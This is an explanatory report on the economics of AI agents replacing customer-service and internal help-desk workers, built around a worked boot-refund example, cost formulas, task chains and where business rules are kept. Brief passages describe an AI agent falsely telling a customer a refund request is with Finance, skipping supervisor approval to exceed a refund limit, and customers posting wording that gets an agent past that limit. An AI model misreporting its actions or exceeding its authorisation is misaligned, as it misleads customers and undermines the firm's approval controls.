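# What happens in firms when AI replaces the people who handle customers and internal requests: the economics and the evidence

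## The people between a firm and its customers, and the software they use

Customer service workers take questions and complaints from a firm's customers, look up accounts, process orders and returns, and record what they did. The United States had about 2.7 million such jobs in 2025, in nearly every industry, at a median wage of $21.53 an hour, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational profile *Customer Service Representatives*. Workers on IT help desks and in human resources offices do similar work inside the firm, for employees who need a new password or want to know how much leave they have left.

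Software now does part of both jobs. An AI agent is a program that runs on a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT. It can hold a conversation and act in the firm's systems, for example by issuing a refund. Call centres have long called their human staff "agents" too, so "service worker" is a clearer term for a person.

Firms began to automate this work long before language models. *Telephone Call Centers* (Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum, 2003) reported that in many banks' call centres, customers completed roughly 80% of calls on their own through a recorded menu. Staff and other capacity still accounted for 60–70% of a typical centre's operating expenses. Staff handled the calls that the menu could not finish, which AI agents now take on.

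### A refund before AI

Suppose a customer buys boots online for $180, and one of the soles comes loose 38 days after they arrive. The customer wants a refund. The shop allows 30 days to return anything for any reason and 90 days to return faulty goods. Its first-line staff may approve refunds of up to $100, and a supervisor must approve anything larger.

The customer opens a chat window and meets an older kind of chatbot. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Taobao, the shopping platform of the Chinese company Alibaba, has used. It retrieves the customer's order history and suggests a solution from a predefined set. On the telephone, a recorded menu would do the same job, and a switch would then send the call to a suitable worker who was free. The shop's chatbot finds the order, counts 38 days and replies that the return period is over, and the customer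 asks for a person.

The request now reaches a first-line service worker. On Taobao, this worker's screen shows the customer's contact details, past orders and earlier conversations next to a searchable library of replies and standard procedures. The boot shop's worker reads the complaint, sees that it concerns a fault and not a change of mind, asks for a photograph and applies the 90-day rule. Because $180 is above the limit, the worker also has to ask a supervisor, and helps other customers while waiting. In Ni and colleagues' data, Taobao's workers needed about 36 seconds on average to establish what was wrong, while the whole chat lasted nearly eight minutes, partly because a worker may have to contact the seller or get approval through another system. Once the supervisor agrees, the worker enters the refund, notes it in the customer's record and tells the customer when to expect the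 money.

If the photograph had left doubt about whether the sole was defective or just worn out, the worker would have passed the case to a returns specialist. Most service operations have such tiers, with cheaper, more general help in front of scarcer, more expensive expertise. Researchers call the front tier a gatekeeper. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, model the gatekeeper's job as a series of attempts to solve the problem. After each failed attempt, the gatekeeper can try the next solution on the list, make a "warm" transfer by staying with the customer to explain the problem to the specialist, or make a "cold" transfer by sending the customer to the next queue without any explanation. A warm transfer takes more of the gatekeeper's time, but the customer doesn't have to start again.

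The front tier can belong to another company. Dada and colleagues interviewed executives and engineers at BlackBeltHelp, an outsourcing provider that runs service desks for colleges and universities. Its workers and chatbots settle most requests and send the rest to experts at the client institution.

### What the person in the middle does

The worker in the boot story did several jobs that are easy to mistake for one. The worker had to recognise the customer's message about a loose sole as a claim for faulty goods, and to find the facts, which were partly in the order history and partly in a photograph that nobody had yet asked for. The worker then had to apply the rules, including the one that sent the request to a supervisor.

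Rules don't cover every case, though, so service workers use discretion. If the sole had come loose on day 91, a sensible worker might have offered a partial refund to keep a good customer. The worker also had to calm someone whom a chatbot had just turned away. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists patience among the occupation's important qualities and notes that dissatisfied customers can make the work stressful. The worker and the supervisor took responsibility for the refund, so if it was a mistake, the shop knows who made the decision and can ask why.

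A firm's system of record is the database it treats as the authoritative account of its customers, orders, staff or money. Salesforce, a large seller of software for managing customer relationships, advertises "a single source of truth" for customer data in its annual report (*Form 10-K*, 2026). A firm's business logic is the set of rules for what its systems may do. In the shop, these include the 30 days, the 90 days and the $100 limit. Some business logic is in software, as when a payment screen blocks a $180 refund without a supervisor's code. Some is in manuals, and some is only in the heads of experienced staff. People disagree about whether business logic will stay in the old systems once AI agents do the work, partly because firms find it expensive to switch from one system of record to another.

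### The same refund with AI

AI can enter this process in two places. One is assistance, where AI advises the service worker, who stays in charge. Alibaba built such an assistant in 2023. During a chat, it produces two lines that only the worker can see, a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution. The worker can send a line with one click, edit it first or ignore it. In the boot shop, the assistant might suggest "faulty item, within 90 days" and draft a message asking for a photograph. The worker still talks to the customer, goes to the supervisor and is responsible for the result. The firm still needs a person for every conversation, although perhaps for fewer minutes.

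When AI replaces the people who handle customers, it deals with the customers directly. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* reserves the term "AI agent" for systems that decide the steps of the work themselves, which excludes simple chatbots. An AI agent needs tools to read the firm's data, such as the order history, and tools to change it, such as a function that starts a refund. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider* (2026), a paper on AI in customer service, similarly describes the AI agent's job as talking with the user, retrieving information, following business rules and changing the firm's records.

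For the boots, the AI agent reads the complaint, looks up the order and the returns policy, asks for the photograph and concludes that the 90-day rule applies. It should then stop, because the refund is $180. OpenAI recommends that an AI agent hand a case over to a person, which is called escalation, in two situations: after repeated failure, such as when it still does not understand the customer after several tries, and before a risky action, such as a large refund. A service worker or supervisor looks at the case and approves the refund, and the AI agent can then finish the job. OpenAI expects firms to relax the check on risky actions as they gain confidence in the system, so the AI agent can come to handle more of the workers' cases with no change in the software.

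Escalation is also a transfer, and it can be warm or cold. Dada and colleagues treat transfers from a chatbot as cold because the customer usually has to start again. An AI agent could do better if it passed on the conversation, the photograph and its reasons.

The steps leave plenty of room for error. Developers test AI agents on simulated service desks, and the traps in those tests are a fair guide to what can go wrong. In one task from *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a customer wants returns, an exchange and refunds for five items from one order. The return period is 45 days, not 30, which makes one more item refundable. The first refund is marked only as "processing", so the AI agent has to check whether it went through. In a task from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), the AI agent may grant a small goodwill credit, but the customer demands a refund far above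 the limit, which needs an approval that Finance has not given. The AI agent would be wrong to promise the refund, or to say that the request is with Finance when nobody has sent it there, though the second reply may well satisfy the customer for a while.

### Containment and resolution

That customer is why two measures of AI service differ. The containment rate is the share of requests that AI closes without a service worker, while a resolution is a request whose problem was actually solved.

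Suppose that 100 customers ask the shop's AI agent for help. It escalates 30 of them and closes the other 70 itself, so the containment rate is 70%. The agent solves the problem for 50 of those 70 customers. Another 12 come back within a few days with the same problem, and 8 give up, perhaps to shop elsewhere next time. The agent has therefore resolved 50 of the 100 requests.

The shop cannot easily see that it solved 50 problems, but it can see who came back, so many firms use repeat contact as a stand-in. Alibaba checks whether the customer returns with the same issue within three days. In Ni and colleagues' data, this happened after 38% of the chats that Taobao's service workers handled, so a closed case is an uncertain sign of a solved problem even when a person closes it. The boot shop would report 58 resolutions by this test, because the test would count the 8 customers who gave up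 as resolved cases. The test can also count a solved problem as unsolved, as when a customer whose refund is on its way writes again to ask where it is.

Containment is also a weak target because a firm can raise it by making a person harder to reach. Sellers of AI agents have begun to criticize such measures themselves. Lazzaro (2026), in *Why customer service leaders are sounding the alarm on containment rate*, an article for the vendor Ada, objects that containment measures whether customers stay in the automated conversation, not whether their problem was solved. Salesforce's *AI Customer Service Automation in Australia*, a guide for buyers, warns that most vendors define success in their own way and tells buyers to be wary of claims that AI "handled" some percentage of cases. Both companies sell competing products and have an interest in how buyers measure success, but the warning is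 sound because percentages from different vendors may not be comparable.

### Requests from inside the firm

An employee who cannot log in is in much the same position as the customer with the boots. The employee starts with a help page or chatbot, then goes to a first-line worker on the IT help desk, then to a systems specialist. The system of record is the directory of staff accounts, and the business logic includes the rule that nobody resets a password before checking who is asking. A question about leave goes to human resources, where the record is the personnel file and the rules cover how many days the employee has earned and which manager must agree. Someone has to use discretion when an employee asks for an extra week because a parent is ill.

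Software companies sell nearly the same product for customer service and for employees' requests. Freshworks' *Form 10-K*, the 2025 annual report of an American vendor, describes one family of service software for customers and another for employees, with versions for human resources, finance, facilities and legal departments. The company's AI agents let employees fix problems and make requests without contacting the service desk. Unlike customers, employees cannot take their business elsewhere after a bad answer. The firm also pays for the hours an employee spends locked out of a computer, but not for the time a customer spends on hold.

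### How firms pay for the software

Much of this software is software as a service (SaaS), which firms rent over the internet. A service desk needs a lot of it. FSCJ's *Technology in Customer Service*, a chapter in a college textbook, lists about twenty technologies, from call routing and ticketing to the customer database. Vendors have usually charged by seat pricing, a fixed fee for each person who uses the software. A single Salesforce customer may have anywhere from one to hundreds of thousands of paying subscriptions, and Freshworks tells investors that its growth depends partly on customers adding users.

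Seat pricing ties the vendor's income to its customers' headcount. If the boot shop has 50 service workers and pays $100 a month for each seat, the vendor earns $60,000 a year. If AI agents handle enough requests that the shop needs only 30 workers, the vendor earns $36,000, even though its software may be handling as many requests as before. *Per-Seat Software Pricing Isn't Dead, but New Models Are Gaining Steam*, an article from the management consultancy Bain, argues that a price per human loses its relevance where AI does the work of entry-level support staff.

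Vendors can charge for the AI's work instead. Usage pricing is a fee for the amount of work, such as each conversation, and outcome pricing is a fee for each successful result. *Intercom keeps seats and adds usage pricing*, from the investor-research firm Sacra, describes how Intercom combines two of these methods. Intercom charges for every member of the support team and adds 99 cents for each request that its AI fully resolves. At that price, the boot shop's vendor would recover the lost $24,000 with a little over 24,000 resolutions a year, or about five per working day for each of the 20 workers who left, which is fewer than any busy service worker handles.

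So the vendor could come out ahead, because a seat costs far less than the person using it. In this example a seat costs $1,200 a year, while the median American service worker earns $44,770. A vendor that charges for resolutions is competing for part of that wage. But it gains only if the shop buys its AI agent from it rather than from a rival, and its costs rise with use because it must pay to run the model on every request. Outcome pricing also reopens the argument about what counts as a resolution, since the bill now depends on whether the 8 customers who gave up count as successes. For the shop, the choice depends on what each attempt costs, how often it fails and how much it costs to fix a failure.

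This raises three questions. The first is how firms reorganise when AI agents take the first tier of requests, including who handles the remaining cases, who writes the rules, and who is responsible for a wrong refund. The second is what happens to companies that sell service software by the seat when their customers need fewer seats. The third is what happens to the jobs of the people who do this work, both inside firms and at outsourcing providers, which are often in other countries.

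## Theory: when it pays to replace a service worker

A firm that wants to put an AI agent in front of its service workers can compare the cost of a case with and without it. Without AI, a service worker handles a case for an average cost of h, which covers wages, software and supervision. With AI first, the firm pays a for the AI's attempt at every case, whether or not the attempt succeeds. The AI agent closes a share s of the cases, which is the containment rate, and escalates the rest. A worker may need longer for an escalated case than for an ordinary one, for example because the customer has to start again, and k is that extra work as a fraction of h. The AI agent also closes some cases wrongly. If e is the share of all cases that it closes wrongly and L is the average loss from each, the average cost of a case is:

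a + (1 − s)(1 + k)h + eL

Suppose h is $6, which pays for about 17 minutes at the median American service worker's wage, and let a = $1, s = 0.6, k = 0.25 and L = $40. The AI's attempt costs $1. Workers still handle 40% of the cases at $7.50 each, which adds $3 to the average cost. If the AI agent wrongly closes 3% of all cases, its errors add $1.20 and the average case costs $5.20, so the firm saves 80 cents. If it wrongly closes 6%, the average case costs $6.40 and the firm would do better to send every case straight to a worker. The break-even point is 5%. The containment rate is 60% in both cases, so a manager who watches only that rate cannot tell whether the AI agent saves money.

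Workers handle 40% of the cases and each case takes 1.25 times as long, so human work falls by half. With k at 0.25, an AI agent that closed fewer than a fifth of the cases would increase the workers' total work.

The boot shop does worse than this example. Its AI agent closed 70 of 100 requests but solved only 50, so e is 20%. At the same prices, AI-first service costs the shop $3.25 a case plus a fifth of L. It pays only if the average wrong closure costs less than $13.75. The 12 customers who came back might each cost less than that, since they need roughly one more contact, but the 8 who gave up are less likely to cost so little if some of them would have bought boots there for years.

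### How far to trust the numbers

The formula also gives a rule for when to escalate. Suppose the AI agent has an answer and must decide whether to close the case or hand it to a worker. Handing it over costs $7.50 of the worker's time. Closing it costs nothing more if the answer is right and $40 if it is wrong. The AI agent should therefore escalate whenever the chance of a mistake is above about 19% ($7.50 / $40). A firm that pushes containment past that point loses money, on average, on each extra case it contains.

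This assumes that the AI agent can estimate its own chance of error and that the cases it passes on are no harder than average, but they usually are harder. Suppose 60 of every 100 cases are easy and cost $4 each, while the other 40 cost $9 each, so the average is still $6. If AI handles exactly the easy cases, workers are left with $3.60 of work per incoming case, or 60% of the original amount, even if every handover is perfect. This is equivalent to setting k to 0.5. At an error rate of 3%, the saving shrinks from 80 cents to 20 cents.

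The reason for the escalation also matters. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, separates cases the AI could not handle from cases in which an algorithm detected that the customer was frustrated or sceptical. In the first kind of case, workers who took over matched the quality of all-human service but needed extra time, which k measures. In the second kind, they were much less able to repair the damage. Part of L can therefore fall on escalated cases too, and the formula leaves this out.

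It also leaves out the mistakes that service workers make, which makes the workers look cheaper than they are. If they wrongly close 2% of cases, their true cost is $6.80, and the AI agent can make mistakes in up to 7% of cases before it costs more than they do.

### Risk, volume and all-or-nothing choices

Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, put the comparison in a more general form. They study a firm that assigns a given task to people or AI at different levels of a hierarchy. Moving work from a person to an AI agent lowers the firm's cost if and only if:

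C′ + λR′ < C + λR

Here C is the person's direct cost and R is the risk of employing them, such as errors, absence or resignation. C′ and R′ are the same quantities for the AI agent, and λ converts risk into money and is higher for firms that mind risk more. The AI agent's risk has separate parts for unreliability, regulatory breaches and reputational harm, and firms weight these parts differently. A bank and a shoe shop could therefore be offered the same AI agent at the same price and rightly make different decisions.

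Their version also includes a fixed cost, which the firm spreads over all its uses of the system. In the $5.20 example, a shop that spends $80,000 a year on connecting the AI agent to its order system and keeping the agent's instructions up to date needs 100,000 cases a year to break even. The fixed cost gives an advantage to large firms and to vendors that can spread the cost of one product over thousands of customers.

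In the basic model, a firm gives AI the whole task if AI is even a cent cheaper once risk is included, so a small fall in the price of AI can move all the work at once. This happens because the model assumes that the costs of AI and of people each rise in proportion to the share of the task they do, which doesn't describe a service desk very well. A firm gives AI password resets and parcel tracking first and disputed refunds last, so the cost of errors rises as AI's share grows. Banerjee and colleagues allow for this by treating different kinds of case as different tasks, so a firm can reasonably use AI for some and people for others.

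They also assume that the price of AI rises no faster with capability than wages do with skill. One result is that, for a given front-line task, AI undercuts only workers above a certain skill level, because they cost more. But that result holds only if the AI agent can do the task. Where a firm pays for skill because the cases are hard, the risk term may well reverse the result.

### Cheaper service brings more contacts

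So far the number of cases has been fixed. But an AI agent answers at once and at any hour, so some customers who would have given up on hold, or not bothered, will now get in touch. If contacts rise by 20%, human work falls by 40% instead of 50%, since 1.2 × 0.5 is 0.6. At $5.20 a case, the firm then spends $6.24 for every case it used to have, up from $6, even though it employs far fewer people. Any increase above about 15% eliminates the saving.

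Whether that is bad depends on what the extra contacts are worth. Dada and colleagues include this response in their model of a service desk. Customers know how long each channel takes and how likely it is to transfer them, and they choose between a worker, a chatbot and staying away. In one example, the best service without a chatbot has three workers, who pass a customer to an expert as soon as their first attempt fails. It earns a profit of 1.70 per period. Adding a chatbot that solves about 30% of requests raises the profit to 2.40 with no other change. If the three workers also stay with each customer until they solve the problem, the better service attracts more customers and the profit rises to 2.70. Cutting the staff to two raises it only slightly more, to 2.82. In this example, a manager who kept all three workers would earn about 4% less than the maximum profit.

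In the same model, however, the best design has no first-line workers when wages are high and the chatbot is cheap to train. The hopeful case also depends on the firm earning revenue from every request it resolves, an assumption that fits a clinic booking appointments better than a shop giving refunds. Some extra contacts also don't reflect new demand. When the 12 boot customers return because the AI agent failed them, the shop's contacts rise by 12% without benefiting anyone.

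### Chains of steps

Handling a case takes a series of steps, which a single cost per attempt doesn't capture. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as an ordered list of steps, all of which the firm must complete. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI attempt it and check the result, repeating until an attempt succeeds. In an AI chain, AI does several steps in a row and a person checks only the last one.

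Suppose the boot shop measures three steps of a refund in a worker's minutes:

| Step | By hand | Checking one AI attempt | Chance that AI succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the order, the policy and earlier messages | 4 | 4 | 95% |
| Judge from the photograph whether the sole was faulty | 1 | 1 | 70% |
| Write the reply and enter the refund | 3 | 1 | 90% |

If the shop considers each step separately, the worker should do the first two. Checking the AI's search means repeating it. Judging the photograph takes the worker one minute alone but an average of 1.4 minutes with AI, because the worker has to check again after each failure. Only the reply is quicker with AI, at 1.1 minutes. Dividing the work this way takes 6.1 minutes in total.

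If AI does all three steps and the worker checks only the finished refund, an attempt succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95 × 0.7 × 0.9), so the worker needs on average 1.7 one-minute checks. This cuts the worker's time by almost three quarters, even though the worker does two of the steps better than AI, because nobody has to check the work between steps. Demirer and colleagues give an example with a harder middle step, where AI succeeds only 30% of the time, and the chain still costs 15.6, compared with 35.4 for the step-by-step choice.

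The order of the steps matters for the same reason. In another of the paper's examples, two steps suit AI fairly well and two suit it badly. If the two kinds alternate, no chain is worthwhile, so the firm uses no AI and the work costs 28. If the same steps are reordered so that the two suitable ones are next to each other, AI does both with one check and the cost falls to about 24. An approval or a question to the seller in the middle of a chat can break a chain. Two service desks with the same share of "automatable" work can therefore get quite different results from the same AI agent.

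Improvements in AI may also reduce costs unevenly. In an example from Demirer and colleagues, two steps cost a total of 14 by hand, and the quality of the AI rises from 0 to 1. Below 0.5, the firm doesn't use the AI, so improvements save nothing. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, AI does the easier step and the total cost falls to a little over 10. Above that, AI does both steps in a chain and the cost drops to 4, so most of the saving comes from the last small part of the improvement. A firm that tried AI and gained little could therefore gain a lot from a slightly better model, provided that it also rearranges the work.

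The model may not fit customer service well, because it assumes that a person checks the end of every chain and catches every failure at a fixed cost. In the refund example, a checker with one minute per attempt would have to spot all of the 40% that go wrong, including those where a polite, well-written reply hides a misjudged photograph. If nobody checks, 40% of refunds are wrong, and at $40 each the errors cost an average of $16 a case, far more than the worker did. The chain argument therefore supports having a few workers check a lot of AI work more strongly than it supports having no workers.

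Demirer and colleagues also assume that an attempt's chance of success does not depend on earlier attempts, and that each step fails independently of the others. In a live chat, a customer may see the first answer before anyone can retry it, and an AI agent that misunderstands a complaint may misunderstand it the same way again. But when one misreading makes several steps fail together, fewer attempts fail overall than if the steps failed independently at the same rates. Demirer and colleagues also treat AI as free to use once the firm has paid for it, which is not true when a vendor charges for each conversation.

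They found some evidence for the pattern by combining American data on the tasks in each occupation with Anthropic's data on the tasks that AI already does. AI tends to do runs of consecutive steps, and it is more likely to do a given step where it also does the neighbouring ones. Workflows with scattered AI-suited steps use less AI than workflows with the same share of such steps closer together. They used a language model to put the occupational tasks in order, but they found the same pattern in business processes that practitioners had put in order. This evidence shows where people use AI, but it doesn't show how much money they save.

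Over time, the firm can also change which tasks each job includes. In the model, the firm pays a worker for every skill the job requires, even while the worker does simple tasks. Splitting a job saves on wages but adds a hand-off, such as an escalation. AI reduces the skills the remaining jobs require, which makes broad jobs cheaper to fill, but it can also make hand-offs cheaper. The theory therefore does not predict whether service jobs will become broader or narrower.

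### Who handles the hard cases

Some cases will still reach people, and economists have a standard model of how firms route them. Luis Garicano showed in 2000 why firms form what he called knowledge hierarchies, such as the tiers of a service desk. Lower tiers pass only the exceptions up to specialists, which saves the specialists' scarce time.

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI to this model. A worker's knowledge, z, is the share of problems the worker can solve alone. If answering each question takes a specialist a fraction t of the time a worker spends on a case, the specialist can support 1 / (t(1 − z)) workers. Workers who know more ask less often, so a specialist can support more of them. With t at 0.25, a specialist can support 10 workers who solve 60% of their cases alone, or 20 who solve 80%.

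The effect of AI depends on where in the hierarchy it fits. If it can work by itself and knows about as much as a front-line worker, it takes over routine cases. The best specialists move to supervising it, and some of the better front-line workers become specialists. The remaining front-line workers get help from less knowledgeable people than before, so they solve fewer cases. The least knowledgeable also lose pay, unless the AI's knowledge is near the top of the workers' range. Ide and Talamàs give Klarna, a payments company that automated over 700 service roles (and later went back to hiring people), as an example of AI working by itself.

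If the AI instead knows as much as a specialist, the weaker specialists go back to routine work, and those who remain have larger teams. Front-line workers take their questions to the AI, which raises the pay of the least knowledgeable. In both cases, people who know exactly as much as the AI lose, and the most knowledgeable people gain.

The most knowledgeable specialists gain from AI, but their gains can shrink as the AI improves. A specialist who supervises AI agents earns the size of the team times the gap between the specialist's knowledge and the AI's. Suppose knowledge is spread evenly across the population and a specialist can solve 95% of cases. Before AI, this person earns about 1.3 times the value of a solved case. With AI that solves 60% of cases, the specialist supervises a team of 10 and earns 3.5 times that value. With AI that solves 80%, the team grows to 20 but pay falls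 to 3, and with AI that solves 90%, the team grows to 40 and pay falls to 2.

AI that can only advise doesn't compete with front-line workers for cases, so the least knowledgeable workers gain the most. This fits experiments in which AI advice helped novices more than experienced staff. A government that restricted AI to advice would reduce differences in pay, but total output would be lower than if AI could work alone.

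Nobody becomes unemployed in the main version of this model, because there is always more work than people and AI together can do. This assumption fits a service desk poorly, because a desk with spare staff can't find more complaints to handle. In an extension where AI is plentiful enough to do all the available work, Ide and Talamàs find that everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job. The extension seems to describe customer service better than the main model does, unless the displaced workers find different work elsewhere.

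The model also ranks people and AI on a single scale. *The Turing Valley* (2024) instead lets each be better at some things. A hierarchy can then send a problem to whichever can solve it, and the two together can solve problems that neither could solve alone. An AI agent may recall every clause of a returns policy and still misread an upset customer, so it isn't obvious whether the AI or a human worker belongs at the top of the hierarchy.

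A more serious difficulty is that AI can be confidently wrong. In Ide and Talamàs's model, an AI agent passes on any problem it cannot solve. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) assumes instead that some wrong answers look just like right ones, so people who know the subject must check them. In this model, the firm hires fewer but more skilled workers if AI does the front-line work, but can hire less skilled ones if AI only assists front-line workers.

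Xu and colleagues also find that the number of workers each specialist supports falls before it rises. Suppose 40 front-line workers send their hard cases to two specialists. If early AI removes 16 front-line jobs but the specialists still get the same number of hard cases, each specialist supports 12 workers instead of 20. That number rises only later, when AI and better-trained workers escalate fewer cases. A firm that cuts its specialists as soon as it installs AI could run short of them when it needs them to catch mistakes.

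Even in the long run, there may be a limit to how many service workers one manager can supervise. In Farach (2026), *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, each team member takes some of a manager's time, and AI removes only the routine part. Suppose a supervisor spends 5% of the working day on each service worker, which allows a team of 20. If 2% is for decisions that a person must make, such as a large refund in a doubtful case, the team can never exceed 50, however good the AI becomes. The limit exists only because of this minimum, which Farach assumes but does not measure. Firms could lower it by letting AI agents approve larger refunds.

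### Many jobs for a small saving

A firm's gain from replacing workers can be tiny compared with the change for those workers. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that automation reduces the demand for labour by displacing workers from the tasks that machines take over, but also increases it by raising productivity, which makes goods cheaper and creates demand for workers elsewhere. New tasks for people can also bring some of the demand back. If a machine is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces, the displacement is just as large but hardly any productivity gain offsets it. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such technologies "so-so".

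The cost formula shows how easily this can happen in customer service. Suppose a firm handles a million cases a year and spends $6 million on service workers, and AI removes $3 million of that work. If the AI agent wrongly closes 3% of cases, the firm spends $1 million on the AI and $1.2 million on errors, and saves $800,000. At an error rate of 4.9%, it saves $40,000, although the same number of people lose their work.

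The outcome can be worse than so-so if the firm doesn't bear the full cost of its errors. Suppose only $15 of the $40 loss from a wrong closure falls on the firm, while the customer bears $25 in lost money and wasted time. At an error rate of 6%, AI-first service now costs the firm $4.90 a case, so the firm adopts it and saves $1.10. Its customers lose $1.50 a case on average, which leaves the firm and its customers together 40 cents a case worse off than with service workers. Competition limits this if customers can see the quality of service before they buy, but people rarely choose a shop for how it handles refunds. The problem is smaller for internal requests, because the firm itself pays for the wasted hours.

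The argument is weaker if AI improves after the firm adopts it. If the price of an attempt falls to 30 cents and the error rate to 1%, the saving grows to $2.30 a case with no further loss of work. Banerjee and colleagues also point to research finding that firms investing in AI have tended to grow in sales and employment. A calculation with a fixed number of cases leaves out that growth. But growth in other departments helps displaced service workers only if they can do the new jobs.

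## Theory: where a firm's rules are kept, and who deals with whom

A firm that puts AI agents in front of its customers has to decide where to keep the rules the agents follow. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, predicted in December 2024 that such rules would move into the agents themselves. He was speaking on a podcast with the investors Bill Gurley and Brad Gerstner, and was asked whether Microsoft's turn to AI would make some of its existing products obsolete (Fisher 2024, *Microsoft CEO*). Nadella replied that business applications "are essentially CRUD databases with a bunch of business logic", according to the transcript in Windows Central's *Hey, why do I need Excel*. CRUD stands for create, read, update and delete, the four things a program can do to a record. The business logic, he said, was "all going to these agents".

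Each application has its own database, rules and screens, and a service worker moves between applications. An AI agent doesn't need the screens and can work in several databases at once. If it also applies the rules, the firm has less reason to care which database it uses and may start to replace the old one. Outlook Business' *Satya Nadella Reveals ‘How AI Agents Will Disrupt SaaS Models’* reports that Nadella called the layer where AI applies the rules the "AI tier" and planned to take the same approach with Dynamics, Microsoft's own family of business applications. He was predicting trouble for one of his own products, but Microsoft also sells AI tools and would gain if he were right.

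### What moves in one refund rule

The boot shop's rule for refunding faulty goods has several parts, and they would not all move.

| Part of the rule | Where it is before AI | Where it is if Nadella is right |
|---|---|---|
| Date, price and payment for the boots | Order and payment databases | The same databases |
| The 90-day limit | Returns manual | The AI agent's instructions |
| Whether the sole was faulty or worn out | The worker's judgement | The AI model's judgement |
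| The $100 limit | Payment screen, which asks for a supervisor's code | The AI agent's instructions |
| Who approved the refund, and why | Customer's record | Customer's record, plus a log of the AI agent's steps |

Facts such as customer records stay in the shop's help-desk software, but most of the decisions move to the AI's written instructions. This makes the rule easier to change, since a manager who wants to raise the limit to $150 can edit a sentence instead of asking a vendor to alter a screen. It also weakens the position of the company that sells the software, because a cheaper database could store the records just as well.

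The shop would have to find all its rules first. Klein and Wieczorek point out in *The Headless Firm* (2026) that most business processes exist only in sequences of screens, people's memories and unwritten exceptions. If the $100 limit exists only in the payment screen, an AI agent that connects directly to the payment database may be able to exceed it.

### The case for leaving rules where they are

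The payment screen always blocks a $180 refund without a code, while an AI agent with the same limit in its instructions will usually obey it. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, point out that an AI agent can take different steps each time it gets the same request, so a successful test does not guarantee the same result next time.

Suppose the shop gets 20,000 refund requests a year for about $180 each, and the AI agent fails to ask for approval in 0.5% of them. It makes 100 refunds without approval. If supervisors would have refused one in ten, the shop loses only $1,800 a year. But customers may learn how to cause the mistake. If someone finds wording that gets the AI agent past the limit and posts it online, the errors will no longer be rare. A payment screen that requires a code doesn't have this problem, because customers can't persuade it to skip that step.

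The shop can avoid the problem by letting the AI agent propose a refund while ordinary software enforces the limit. Klein and Wieczorek, who expect AI agents to take over a great deal of work, also want a layer between the agents and the databases that checks every proposed change against the firm's policy. This design moves the rules out of the old applications, as Nadella predicted, but the strict ones don't depend on a language model.

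Hydari and Muzaffar describe a slower problem, which they call rule debt. It builds up when staff write rules into AI agents' instructions and nobody owns, tests or dates the rules. Suppose the shop has separate AI agents for chat and email, and it shortens the period for faulty sale goods from 90 days to 60. A manager updates the manual and the chat instructions but forgets the email ones. For months, customers who use chat are told 60 days and customers who email are told 90. Service desks already had a version of this problem because experienced staff kept some of the rules in their heads, and written instructions are at least easier to search. But with AI, anyone can add a rule in a sentence, and the software will apply it to thousands of cases.

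Older systems also control who may do what, and they record who did it. The supervisor's code permits the refund and identifies the person responsible. An AI agent that works across several systems needs permissions in each, and the shop has to decide whether to give the agent its own permissions or let it use those of the employee it is helping. Hydari and Muzaffar argue that firms must log the agent's steps and choices as well as the result, because the agent may take different steps to the same result next time.

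Replacing the database itself is harder still. Klein and Wieczorek note that a firm has to move the data, reconcile the old and new versions, repair other programs that depend on the old one and risk trouble in an audit, among other things. They expect firms to keep their customer databases but swap the AI agents that work on top of them, such as those that sort requests. They expect even less change in core financial ledgers. AI could make replacement easier by matching the fields of one database to another, but earlier attempts to break up such systems stalled because integration was so complex. Nadella's prediction is therefore more plausible for rules than for databases.

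The owner of a database can also refuse access or charge for it, and may have a competing AI agent to sell. In August 2025, for example, Amazon changed the file that lists which parts of its website automated visitors should avoid, to restrict programs from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*. Amazon has its own AI shopping tools, including a chatbot called Rufus.

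Amazon did this as a retailer, to visitors who paid it nothing for access. A firm that rents its customer database is in a better position, because it can insist on access for its AI agents when it renews the contract. But this works only if the firm can credibly threaten to leave, which is harder when switching costs are high.

### Why firms do some work themselves

Rules and databases are one reason for a firm to keep work inside, but economists have a more general one. In 1937 Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets work well. He answered that using a market costs money, because a buyer has to find prices, negotiate a contract and make sure the other side keeps to it. A firm does a job itself when directing its own employees costs less than using the market.

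Suppose the boot shop's staff handle a case for $6, of which $1 is the cost of managing them. An outsourcing provider charges $4.50, but the shop would spend another $2 a case on negotiating, explaining its policies and checking the provider's work. That brings the total to $6.50, so the shop keeps the work in-house. If AI cuts the $2 to $1, outsourcing costs $5.50 and the shop should switch. But AI can also help the shop manage its own staff. If that cost falls from $1 to 40 cents, handling a case in-house costs $5.40 and the shop should keep the work. Cheaper coordination can therefore make firms smaller or larger, depending on which kind of coordination becomes cheaper.

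Klein and Wieczorek accept this but expect the market side to win in some industries because of how the cost of connecting systems grows. If 10 programs each need a custom connection to all the others, somebody has to maintain 45 connections, and an eleventh program adds 10 more. If they all use a shared standard, 10 connections are enough and the eleventh program adds one. One such standard is the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's open standard for connecting AI to outside tools. Earlier standards for linking business software often failed because a small change in one program broke its connections to others. Klein and Wieczorek think language models can handle such changes because the models can recognize when two differently named fields mean the same thing.

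Once connecting is cheap, the main cost is checking. In a slightly simplified form of their model, checking a task that involves k providers costs:

b·k^γ + d·q·k²

The term b·k^γ is the cost of checking each provider's work separately. If the firm can reuse its tests, γ is below 1 and this cost grows less than proportionally with k. The term d·q·k² is the cost of checking that the providers' results agree, where q is the share of providers whose results must agree. The constants b and d convert the two kinds of checking into money.

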